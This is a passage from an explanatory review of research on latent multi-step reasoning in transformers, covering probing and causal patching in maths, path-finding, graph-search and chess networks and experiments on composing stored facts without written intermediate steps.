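The probe takes its reading only after the two names have passed through all the model's layers, so the model may have worked out the dependency while processing them rather than "in advance". The control with random weights doesn't rule this out, because a random network can't work out dependencies at any point. The experiment shows that the trained network can determine within one forward pass how any two quantities are related, but not that it had already done so for every pair.

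Ye and colleagues connect the probes to the model's behaviour. When the model wrote an unnecessary quantity in answer to a changed question, the probe had marked that quantity as needed before the solution began in about half to two thirds of cases on the medium data and roughly four fifths on the hard data. In wrong solutions, the probe for whether the next line could compute a quantity was only 57% to 76% accurate on the first quantity the model got wrong, compared with about 99% overall.

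These results are correlational. A confusing problem could cause separate errors in the probe and the model, and Ye and colleagues never changed a hidden state to test whether the solution would change.

### Why depth might matter

Ye and colleagues trained models of five depths, each in two sizes, the larger with about twice as many parameters. The table compares four of the smaller models, with 8 to 20 layers, to the larger four-layer model on hard problems with the question at the end. Each score is the best from two training runs and two ways of generating text.

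| Layers | Width | 21 operations (%) | 28 (%) | 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (larger size) | 1,920 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 960 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 82.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 84.3 |
| 16 | 640 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 576 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 87.4 |

The paper's introduction highlights a 16-layer model with a width of 576 that beat the four-layer model with a width of 1,920. But in the paper's list of models, the 16-layer model has a width of 640, and the 20-layer model has a width of 576. Both the 16-layer and 20-layer models beat the four-layer model by about 60 points on the longest problems, with half as many parameters.

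Most of the difference appears between four and eight layers. Beyond eight, the gains are only a few points, which is less than the replication found between two runs of the same model. The four-layer result may also exaggerate the effect of depth. The wider four-layer model averaged 69% across all the tests, and the narrower one averaged 72%. A wider network can compute anything a narrower one can, so training must have gone less well for the wider model. Ye and colleagues used the same learning rate for every shape, and a different one might have helped.

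Ye and colleagues explain the benefit of depth by running the probe for needed quantities at every layer. Early layers identify the quantities one step away from the question, and later layers identify those further back, up to eight steps away. They infer that the network works backwards from the question through successive layers. This fits the theory that a chain of dependent steps needs depth, but they don't claim that eight steps need eight layers. A network that repeatedly doubled its reach would also find near quantities first, and would reach eight steps after three doublings. They add that the need for depth would disappear if the training solutions included this backward reasoning, which ordinary solutions rarely do.

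### A path-finding network taken apart

Researchers have causally tested a similar backward search in a much smaller network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees. The input lists the links of a 16-node tree, then the goal, which is at the end of a branch, and then the root, where the path starts. The model then writes the path one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the complete path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

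The hard part is choosing the first step. Suppose the links are 3→7, 3→5, 7→2, 7→9 and 2→8, the root is 3 and the goal is 8. Nothing about node 3 indicates whether to go to 7 or 5. Working backwards from the goal is easy because every node except the root has exactly one parent. Going back from 8 leads to 2, then 7, then 3, so the first step must be to 7. The model has to do this search before it writes anything.

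Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network uses this method. The first layer stores each link's parent at the position of its child and copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the model makes its prediction. The attention step in the second layer looks up the goal's parent and adds it at that last position. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node found by the layer before it, climbing one level. Since the first layer doesn't climb, a network with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ levels this way, which is five here.

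They tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If the account is right, the third layer's attention output matters only because it identifies the node two levels above the goal. Replacing that output with one from a different tree should then do little harm, as long as the node two levels above the goal is the same. If the original output carried anything else the network relied on, the network's predictions would get worse. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all of its performance after such replacements. This is much stronger evidence than the probes on the mathematics model, because it tests both whether the network uses the intermediate result and whether the description leaves out anything important.

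For longer paths, the network uses two other methods. It runs the same backward search from several other nodes in parallel, storing the partial paths at positions the task no longer needs, such as those of commas, and its last layers then join the partial paths that overlap. When the experimenters replaced the hidden states at these storage positions, predictions changed little for paths of up to five steps but substantially for longer ones. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) notes that they did not work out how the joining happens.

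The other method is a guess. The last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, because a childless node is a dead end. This works well on long paths in small trees, since a 12-step path uses 13 of the 16 nodes and leaves only three for side branches. The guess would often fail in a larger tree with many long branches, but testing would not have shown this because the test trees came from the same distribution as the training trees. The 99.7% therefore comes from both a real search procedure and a shortcut.

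Brinkmann and colleagues say that their findings don't show a general ability to reason in transformers. They examined in detail only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, and the network used different tokens for a node as a parent and as a child.

The main search in Brinkmann and colleagues' network is also slower than it could be, because it climbs one level at a time, although the network's parallel searches partly make up for this. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction for directed graphs in which every layer after the second doubles how far ahead the model can check for a route.

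Written steps could replace these layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of tree problem with a one-layer transformer that writes the path from the goal back to the root, then from the root to the goal. If a model is trained only on the forward paths, its training data doesn't include the backward path, so it has to compute that path in its layers.

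## Learning to search within one forward pass

A model that writes out its steps still has to choose each one, and choosing a step can take more computation than carrying it out. Suppose a problem states that mammals have fur, furry animals shed, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. The task is to prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver. The model could validly start by inferring that Alice has fur or that she is warm-blooded, but only the second inference leads to the goal. To know this before writing anything, the model has to follow both lines of argument, or work backwards from shivering, within a single forward pass.

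Brinkmann and colleagues' network did this in trees, where no node has more than one parent. In most problems, a conclusion can follow from several premises, so a node can have several parents. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers can learn to search graphs of this kind, and whether larger models learn to do so more easily.

### The task and the training graphs

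The model receives a list of one-way links between vertices, with no loops, along with a start vertex and a goal vertex. It must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. In the problem about Alice, each statement is a vertex and each rule is a link.

Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps a model must search before the right choice is clear. If $P$ is the path to the goal and the $S_i$ are the paths from the start that share no other vertex with it, the lookahead is

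$L = \min\{|P|, \max_i |S_i|\}$.

The formula takes the smaller number because a search can end either by reaching the goal or by running out of other routes. Both of Alice's routes have two steps, so the lookahead is 2. Without the rule about shedding, "has fur" would be a dead end after one step, and the lookahead would be 1.

They generated training graphs in three ways. In the naive distribution, each new vertex has one to four parents chosen at random from the earlier vertices. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur in graphs of 41 vertices. In the star distribution, several chains of equal length lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

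In the balanced distribution, every lookahead appears equally often. The generator first builds a chain from the start to the goal, then adds other chains at least as long. With only these chains, a model could use a shortcut, because the start would be the only vertex without a parent and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start and extra vertices with random links.

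The main model had six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16. Each token also had a separate slot for every vertex name and every input position. With 41 vertices and 128 positions, these slots take at least 169 numbers, so the 16 dimensions were presumably additional working space. Training used 883 million freshly generated examples, none of which appeared in the test sets.

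The model trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, which was rare in its training data. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naive graphs. The model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20, the most that fits in the input, was almost perfect on all three types of graph. Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

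### Path merging

The trained network searches from every vertex at once, using a method Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each vertex's hidden state stores a set of vertices, either those it can reach or those that can reach it, and each layer merges some of these sets.

An example graph has two routes out of vertex 1, 1→2→3→4→5 and 1→6→7→8→9, and the goal is vertex 5. In the backward version of the method, each vertex stores itself and the vertices that can reach it.

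| | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5, the goal | Set at vertex 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| After layer 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 8, 9 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After layer 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

In layer 1, every vertex copies from its parent. In layer 2, it copies from its parent again, but the parent's set has grown, so vertex 5's set gains vertex 3. In layer 3, vertex 5 copies from vertex 3, two places back, and gets vertices 1 and 2. The goal's set now contains 2 but not 6, so the next step must be to 2. On a longer path, layer 4 would copy from four places back and extend the reach to eight places. Saparov and colleagues found this pattern in the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, whose first four layers copy from one, one, two and four places back. The pattern is a learned version of the doubling method that theorists had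 proposed.

The search direction was less consistent across layers in the model trained on lookaheads up to 12. Layers 1 and 4 seemed to search backwards from the goal, and layers 2 and 3 forwards from the start. Saparov and colleagues think the direction may depend on the random starting weights.

Neither model always merged the largest sets available, which helps explain why the second one failed above 14. A network that doubled its reach at every layer would go from 8 directly to 16, so if it could handle 12, it could also handle 16. But six layers were more than the training problems required, so training put no pressure on the network to merge efficiently. The network learned an internal reasoning procedure, but one adapted to the range of difficulty in its training problems.

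### How they extracted the algorithm

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the model's computation for one graph at a time. They set each attention weight, one at a time, to zero or to a large value. They counted a weight as important if changing it lowered the score of the model's answer enough, or if it changed an important weight in the last layer.

Next they worked out what information each important weight depended on. They replaced one vertex name with an unused one, or blanked out one position, and checked whether the attention score between the two tokens changed. Then, starting from the first layer, they kept only the attention steps whose required information had arrived through earlier steps and whose result led to the output. This left a diagram of how information had travelled through the network for that graph.

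The analysis covered 2,000 graphs, 100 at each lookahead. A graph counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the correct path into the final position. Path merging explained almost all graphs in the trained models, but the analysis did not find it in a network with random weights.

However, the analysis discarded any attention step that was neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex reachable from the start or goal. It is therefore good evidence that path merging occurs, but weak evidence that nothing else does. Saparov and colleagues say that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside it. The causal scrubbing that Brinkmann and colleagues used is a stricter test for other mechanisms.

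### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with a hidden dimension of 16 on graphs of increasing maximum size. For each size, they did 14 runs with different random starting weights and compared them after 236 million examples. They counted a run as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. As the graphs got larger, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero.

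They then kept the maximum at 31 vertices and increased the model's width. Larger models reached an intermediate plateau sooner, but size had no visible effect on how much training they needed to get from there to a full solution. The result was the same for models with the attention and position encoding standard in language models.

Lack of capacity can't explain the failures at 31 vertices. The lookahead in such a graph is at most 15, and eight layers are more than enough for that if each one doubles the reach. Some networks of this kind do learn the task, but training often fails to find the solution, and extra width did not make it easier to find. These runs provide little evidence about extra depth, which in theory matters more for search.

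Saparov and colleagues also tried two versions of the task with written steps. One was depth-first search, which follows a route to its end, then returns to the last junction with an untried branch. The model received the graph and the vertices visited so far, and predicted the next vertex to visit. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 35 vertices, larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computation overall.

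In the other version, called selection-inference, the model alternates between picking a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child and naming such a child. Four-layer models again struggled on larger graphs, and increasing the model's size on graphs of up to 45 vertices didn't help. On large graphs, the models were good at picking the vertex but poor at naming the child. Naming a child requires no lookahead, since the model only has to find a link in the list and check that its end hasn't been visited. So at least part of the difficulty with large graphs seems to come from learning to look things up in a long list, rather than from search itself.

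### How far these results reach

Saparov and colleagues infer in their abstract that larger models will not acquire robust search abilities. Their experiments support the narrower claim that widening small transformers doesn't make search easier to learn when the models are trained from scratch on this one task, with a few hundred million examples. Large language models have many more layers and attention heads, and have usually learned to look things up in text long before they encounter a search problem. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models, looped transformers or a curriculum (training on easier problems first) might succeed.

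Theoretical work gives some support to using a curriculum. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model that explores a tree one move at a time. The model trains on trees one level deep, then on trees two levels deep with all but one group of weights frozen, and can then search much deeper trees. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written traces. On dense graphs with $N$ vertices, one layer would need a representation whose size grows with $N^2$, while two layers need only about $N \log N$. But this proof assumes a symmetrical set of training graphs and a first layer that is already in place. Both results concern search spread over many passes, so neither shows that a model can learn to carry out a long search within one pass.

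### When the graph is in the weights

In all these experiments, the graph was part of the input. A language model also has to reason about relations it learned in training, for example that one event causes another, which causes a third. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers, each on one fixed graph. Each training example named two vertices and said whether a path led from the first to the second. They then tested the models on pairs left out of training.

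In some graphs, a network can tell whether one node can be reached from another without searching. In a street grid where all traffic goes north or east, for example, one junction can be reached from another exactly when it is no further south and no further west. A network that learned two coordinates for each junction could answer every question by comparing them. For two separate chains, A→B→C and D→E→F, no single ordering of the letters gives the right answers, because it has to put either A before D or D before A, and neither can be reached from the other.

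Roy and Saparov varied the size of the vector for each vertex from 32 to 1,024 numbers. Larger models did better on two-dimensional grids with 100 vertices, where accuracy approached 100%, but they did no better on 100 vertices divided into ten chains, and their test loss increased. Grids with more dimensions were also harder, and larger models helped little.

More data improved test accuracy in cases where larger models didn't. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 vertices in total, about 80% for 100, and close to 100% for 200 or more. The larger number of examples explains much of this improvement. Ten chains of five vertices contain only 100 connected pairs, at least 20 of which go to the test set, while ten chains of 80 vertices contain 31,600 pairs.

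The accuracies are consistent with the network learning coordinates, although Roy and Saparov did not look for them in the hidden states. If it does learn them, it has learned a good way to store one graph rather than a method of searching, and it would need new coordinates for a new graph. Model size helped most on the graphs that simple coordinates can summarize.

### Learning chess from the output of a search

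Chess provides a harder test with much larger networks. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move, so producing all 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computation. The transformers learned to predict each estimate from only the position and the move, with no data from the search itself.

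A transformer rates each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the one with the highest rating. The largest transformer had 270 million parameters, 16 layers and a width of 1,024. The table shows each program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from a tournament among the programs, and the share of 10,000 puzzles it solved. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that normally combines a network with a search.

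| Player | Searches while playing? | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, 400 search simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

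Memorisation can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Against humans on the website Lichess, the largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It sometimes played aimlessly in won positions, so in these games, when its top five moves all seemed certain to win, Stockfish confirmed this and chose among them.

The transformer is still 412 points below its teacher and would be expected to score less than 10% in a match between them. Increasing the parameter count from 9 to 136 million added 234 points, or about 60 per doubling, but the final doubling added 40. At that rate, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings. This extrapolation is rough because each rating is uncertain by about 15 points and the amount of data stayed the same. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would be enough.

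They also varied depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of a smaller set of puzzles. As in Ye and colleagues' mathematics experiments, most of the gain came between four and eight layers. The dip at four layers shows that something besides depth also affected the results.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

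A network could reach a high rating either by considering future moves or by learning very good rules of thumb about positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network, which proposes a move in one forward pass. The network has 15 layers, a width of 768 and 109 million parameters. Like Ruoss and colleagues' transformers, it was trained on the results of a search, in this case one that used an earlier network. It has a hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares it uses to store information.

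Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the state of h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach that square until two turns later.

They tested this with activation patching, using activations from a slightly altered board that changed Leela's preference but had little effect on the weaker network. Patching the target square of the third move (h4 in this example) after layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct move enough that a 50% probability would fall to 13%. On average, even the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved had less than a third of this effect on the log odds.

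One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between these two squares, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the odds by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe also predicted the third move's target square from the hidden states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

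The patching results show that Leela uses information about a future move. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply wasn't a capture on the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not determine what algorithm Leela uses or test whether it compares several lines of play. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term and disputes that the results show an algorithm.

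*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed some of these gaps. It found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh, which seems to be close to the network's limit. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other, so it seems to consider alternatives. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, but no single head mattered much when all three moves went to different squares. Leela may therefore have several specialised ways of looking ahead, although it handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

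Even when the look-ahead works, its result doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off Leela's preferred move after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. About 46% of the lines in these puzzles ended in checkmate. The patching and probing results resembled those on solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still operating.

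The late layers tended to favour safe moves, while most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the hidden states to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The training objective didn't cause these errors, since Leela's own training search would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move in these positions. Leela had apparently applied a preference for safety that works in ordinary games to positions where it was wrong. The full engine finds the correct moves with enough search.

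## Combining stored facts without writing the middle step

A path-finding problem lists its links in the prompt, and a chess network receives the whole board as input. But when someone asks a language model what year Barack's wife was born, the prompt contains neither of the two facts needed. The model has to retrieve both from its weights, and it has to identify Michelle before it can look up her birth year. Michelle is the bridge entity, the unstated middle result that links the two hops. Unless the model writes her name first, it has to do the second lookup in the layers that remain after the first.

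Released models give mixed results on questions that require combining stored facts without writing the middle step. A right answer may come from a training sentence that stated it outright, and nobody can fully search the training data to rule this out. Experimenters therefore train models on invented facts that no other text contains.

### Generalisation that arrives late

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts. They trained a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 768 on all the facts, along with a sample of two-hop questions and answers. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. Every entity and relation has its own token, so the question about Barack's wife would be three tokens long ("Barack", "wife", "born in"), and the model has to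 predict the fourth.

In one run, the training data contained 273,600 two-hop questions, which is 7.2 for every unreserved fact and about 38% of those possible. The network fitted its training data almost perfectly after 14,000 steps, but up to then it had never got more than 9.2% of new questions right. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on new questions rose slowly, coming close to 100% after about fifty times as many steps. This late change from memorising to generalising is called grokking. On questions that combined two reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

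The number of training questions per fact determined how soon grokking occurred. When Wang and colleagues added more entities but kept this ratio fixed, the delay before grokking stayed about the same. When they raised the ratio, the delay shrank. At 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training questions, but at that ratio the training data contains about 95% of all possible questions. Larger models needed fewer steps but generalised to the same kinds of questions.

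### Two lookups in sequence

Wang and colleagues combined patching with the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate hidden state into token scores as if it had come from the last layer. After grokking, the hidden state at "wife" encoded Michelle by layer 5. The hidden state at "born in" still encoded only the relation, and changing Barack to someone else had no effect on it. The last three layers then combined the two at the final position and produced 1964.

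The first half of this circuit existed before grokking began. The logit lens could already find Michelle at layer 5 when the network was getting nearly all new questions wrong, but replacing that hidden state hardly affected the output. The network was probably answering the training questions from memory, going straight from the three tokens to the answer. During grokking, the layer-5 state began to affect the answer much more, which suggests that the network was learning the second lookup.

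Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Memorisation requires storing the 40,000 facts and the 273,600 answers, or 313,600 items in all. The two-lookup circuit requires at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 items. Training usually includes weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights towards zero and so eventually favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier.

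### Why one copy of a fact is not enough

The same circuit explains why the network fails on reserved facts. Suppose the training data states that Michelle was born in 1964 but never uses this fact in a two-hop question. The network can store the fact in its lower layers and answer direct questions about it. But in the question about Barack's wife, the network identifies Michelle only at layer 5, after the layers that hold her birth year have run. The network would need a second copy of the fact in its upper layers, and nothing in training has led it to store one there.

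Comparisons don't have this problem, because neither lookup depends on the other. To say whether Barack is older than Michelle, a network needs both ages, but it can look up each one separately. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and reserved 10% of the facts. The network again generalised only after long training, but it also succeeded on the reserved facts. Patching and the logit lens indicated that the lower layers retrieved both values in parallel and the upper layers compared them, so the network needed only one copy of each fact.

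If the lack of a second copy causes the failure, letting the upper layers use the first copy should fix it. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The network then learned to answer two-hop questions about reserved facts, though much more slowly than questions about the other facts.

### The second hop is the obstacle

Wang and colleagues' hard test took both facts from the reserve, so it couldn't show which hop failed. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same data but scored the hops separately. This team is not the one that ran the school mathematics experiments.

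| First fact | Second fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| used in two-hop training questions | used | learned after memorisation |
| reserved | used | learned later still |
| used | reserved | never learned |
| reserved | reserved | never learned |

Learning therefore has three stages: memorisation, generalisation to new pairings of familiar facts, and generalisation to reserved facts in the first hop. The third stage occurred when 80% or 95% of the facts appeared in two-hop training questions, but not at 50% or 30%. On three-hop questions, the model again generalised to reserved facts only in the first hop. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, went through the same stages, though its accuracy fluctuated widely in the third.

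Ye and colleagues then took some ordinary facts and removed them only from the second position in training questions. The network still saw them as single facts and in the first position. It failed on new questions that needed them in the second position, and did as well as before on the others. So the network had learned a set of second-hop facts that it could attach to almost any first hop, rather than a rule for looking up any known fact about the bridge entity. This is more general than memorising whole questions, but it works only for facts that appeared in the second position during training.

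They also used a more demanding form of patching, in which they copied the hidden state for the bridge entity from one question into another with a different second relation. If the state for Michelle goes into a question about the employer of Tom's brother, the answer should become Michelle's employer, and only that exact answer counted as a success. This worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and almost never before the network had started to generalise. Yet even in the memorisation stage, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92% of cases. As with the probes discussed earlier, being able to read a value did not mean that the network used it.

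The hidden states did become more consistent as accuracy rose. Early in training, the states for one bridge entity pointed in different directions depending on the question that led to it. Later they became similar, first for ordinary facts and then for reserved ones, and accuracy on the matching questions rose at about the same time. In the larger model, the states became consistent well before accuracy on new questions caught up. Ye and colleagues conclude that consistent states are necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, because the network must also learn the second lookup.

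### What the upper layers learn from single facts

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a network's upper layers don't pick up a usable copy of a single fact, even though all the layers take part in learning it. When the network processes "Michelle, born in", the lower layers find 1964, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. But to answer a two-hop question, the upper layers have to take Michelle as an input and find 1964 themselves.

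Zhang and colleagues first tested this by fitting a linear map from the hidden state after layer 5 to the one after the last layer, both at the position that predicts the answer. The map was almost exact for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass on a finished result, but much worse for two-hop questions. This difference is weak evidence about how the upper layers compute. At layer 5 the bridge entity is still at a different position, so no map from the answer-predicting position alone could produce the answer.

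Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation directly in a second experiment. They trained the upper layers further on the reserved facts, using a pair of hidden states as input instead of tokens, one for the entity and one for the relation. These layers would receive the entity and relation in the same form in a two-hop question. The additional training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy rose substantially on the two types that had always failed.

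They also repeated the experiment with weights shared across layers. In the standard network, the layer-5 state for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about 0 to the state the network forms in layer 1 when it reads that entity's name. With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. The lower layers could now process a bridge entity the network had computed, such as Michelle, much like one written in the input. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was reserved and 84% when both were.

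### Data and layers per hop

Longer chains increase both requirements. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2-type models on chains of two, three and four facts, such as "the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer". Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations. They started with 20,000 two-hop questions and increased the number for longer chains, up to a hundredfold, until accuracy on new questions passed 80%.

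| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16 million |
| Training questions that were enough | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Enough if easier questions came first | – | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The number of training questions the models needed grew tenfold with each hop, although it fell as a share of the possible questions. With fewer questions than this, the models learned almost nothing. Accuracy was only 6.3% with a million four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, and the number needed also rose steeply, by factors of five and four, on a smaller version of the data with 10 relations. However, three chain lengths and a few fixed data sizes can't establish the exact curve. On the smaller version, models with up to 770 million parameters needed as much data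 as the smallest model.

The models need so much training data mostly because there are so many possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains, even though the model still had to combine four facts. This suggests that the models need training on a good sample of the combinations before a general method becomes useful.

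The last row of the table comes from a curriculum that began with two-hop questions. Training on four hops this way took 100,000 four-hop questions plus 132,000 easier ones, compared with 2 million without a curriculum. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less. The order seems to matter because the network can build each lookup on those it already has.

Patching showed that the lookups run in order from lower layers to higher ones. The first bridge entity mattered mainly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in higher layers. They all formed at the last position in the prompt. The starting person's name comes near the end of these questions, so the positions of the relations before it can't contain any of the lookup results.

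Yao and colleagues then trained shallower models on the smaller version, with as much data as the 12-layer model had needed.

| Accuracy (%) | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Models needed about one more layer for each additional hop to exceed 90% accuracy. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and a shallow model might do better with more data or a different training setup.

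They also prove a lower bound on depth. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the entity the question starts from, then for some sets of relations a model needs at least

$L \ge \dfrac{k}{8pdH}$

layers for $k$ hops, where $p$ is the number of bits per stored number, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. The bound grows linearly with the number of hops, like the depth in the experiment, but it is far too weak to explain the results. For a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle a chain of a million hops. The evidence that these models need roughly one layer per hop comes from the experiments.

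### Why links in the prompt need fewer layers

Sanford and colleagues' six-layer models learned to follow up to 16 hops through a string of letters, while Yao and colleagues' five-layer models learned to follow four hops through stored facts. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks and training differ, but studies of the internals of such networks suggest two reasons for the gap.

One reason is that every layer can use the same copy of a fact in the prompt. The fact has its own position in the text, its hidden state passes up through the network, and attention can find it at any depth. A stored fact is available only in the layers whose weights hold it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, whose experiments are described below, suggest a similar reason why models combine facts in the prompt more easily. They speculate that attention can reach both facts at once, without retrieving anything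 from the feedforward weights.

The other reason is that doubling needs a hidden state for every vertex. In the bus line example, every town had its own entry, so the network could extend them all in parallel. A question about Barack's wife has no position for Michelle or for the other people in the model's memory, so the network follows the chain one fact at a time.

Facts in the prompt are not always easier to use, however. In a variant of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues removed the reserved entities' values from training and left only some comparisons between these entities and others. After long training, their small network compared pairs of such entities with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing would score 33%. It had inferred most of the missing values during training, although it was never trained to state them, and so had done much of the search before the test. GPT-4-Turbo and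 Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models at the time, received thousands of the facts in the prompt and scored between 11% and 37%.

### Teaching new facts to a language model

Large language models differ from these networks mainly in how much they already know before anyone teaches them an invented fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people. In a typical case, the models learn that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then must answer where Russ's spouse was born.

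There were 693 such pairs of facts, each expressed in 30 wordings. For 450 of them, training also included the two-hop question, both with written steps and with an immediate answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The other 243 pairs formed the test set. All four models learned the single facts well and answered the test questions well with written steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models did not even assign a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer taken from another question.

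Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to fix this in Llama. In one experiment, they trained the first fact of each pair into lower layers and the second into higher layers, so that the model could look them up in the right order. In the other, they added a training reward for having the bridge entity in the model's hidden state at layer 10. Neither helped. With the second method, the model learned to form the bridge entity for the training questions but not for the test questions.

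| How the model learned the facts | Immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Both by fine-tuning, in separate documents | chance |
| The same, with the facts placed in ordered layers | chance |
| The same, with a training signal for the bridge entity | chance |
| Both by fine-tuning, in the same document | above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among ten unrelated pairs | above chance |
| First by fine-tuning, second from pre-training | about 20% correct |

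The model may succeed with shared documents without doing two lookups. If Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, it can link Russ directly to Showing. The test in the last row rules out this shortcut. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created the person's favourite language. No document linked the person to Scala's creator, so the model had to combine the two facts. It knew only about 65% of the second facts when asked directly, which limited how well it could do.

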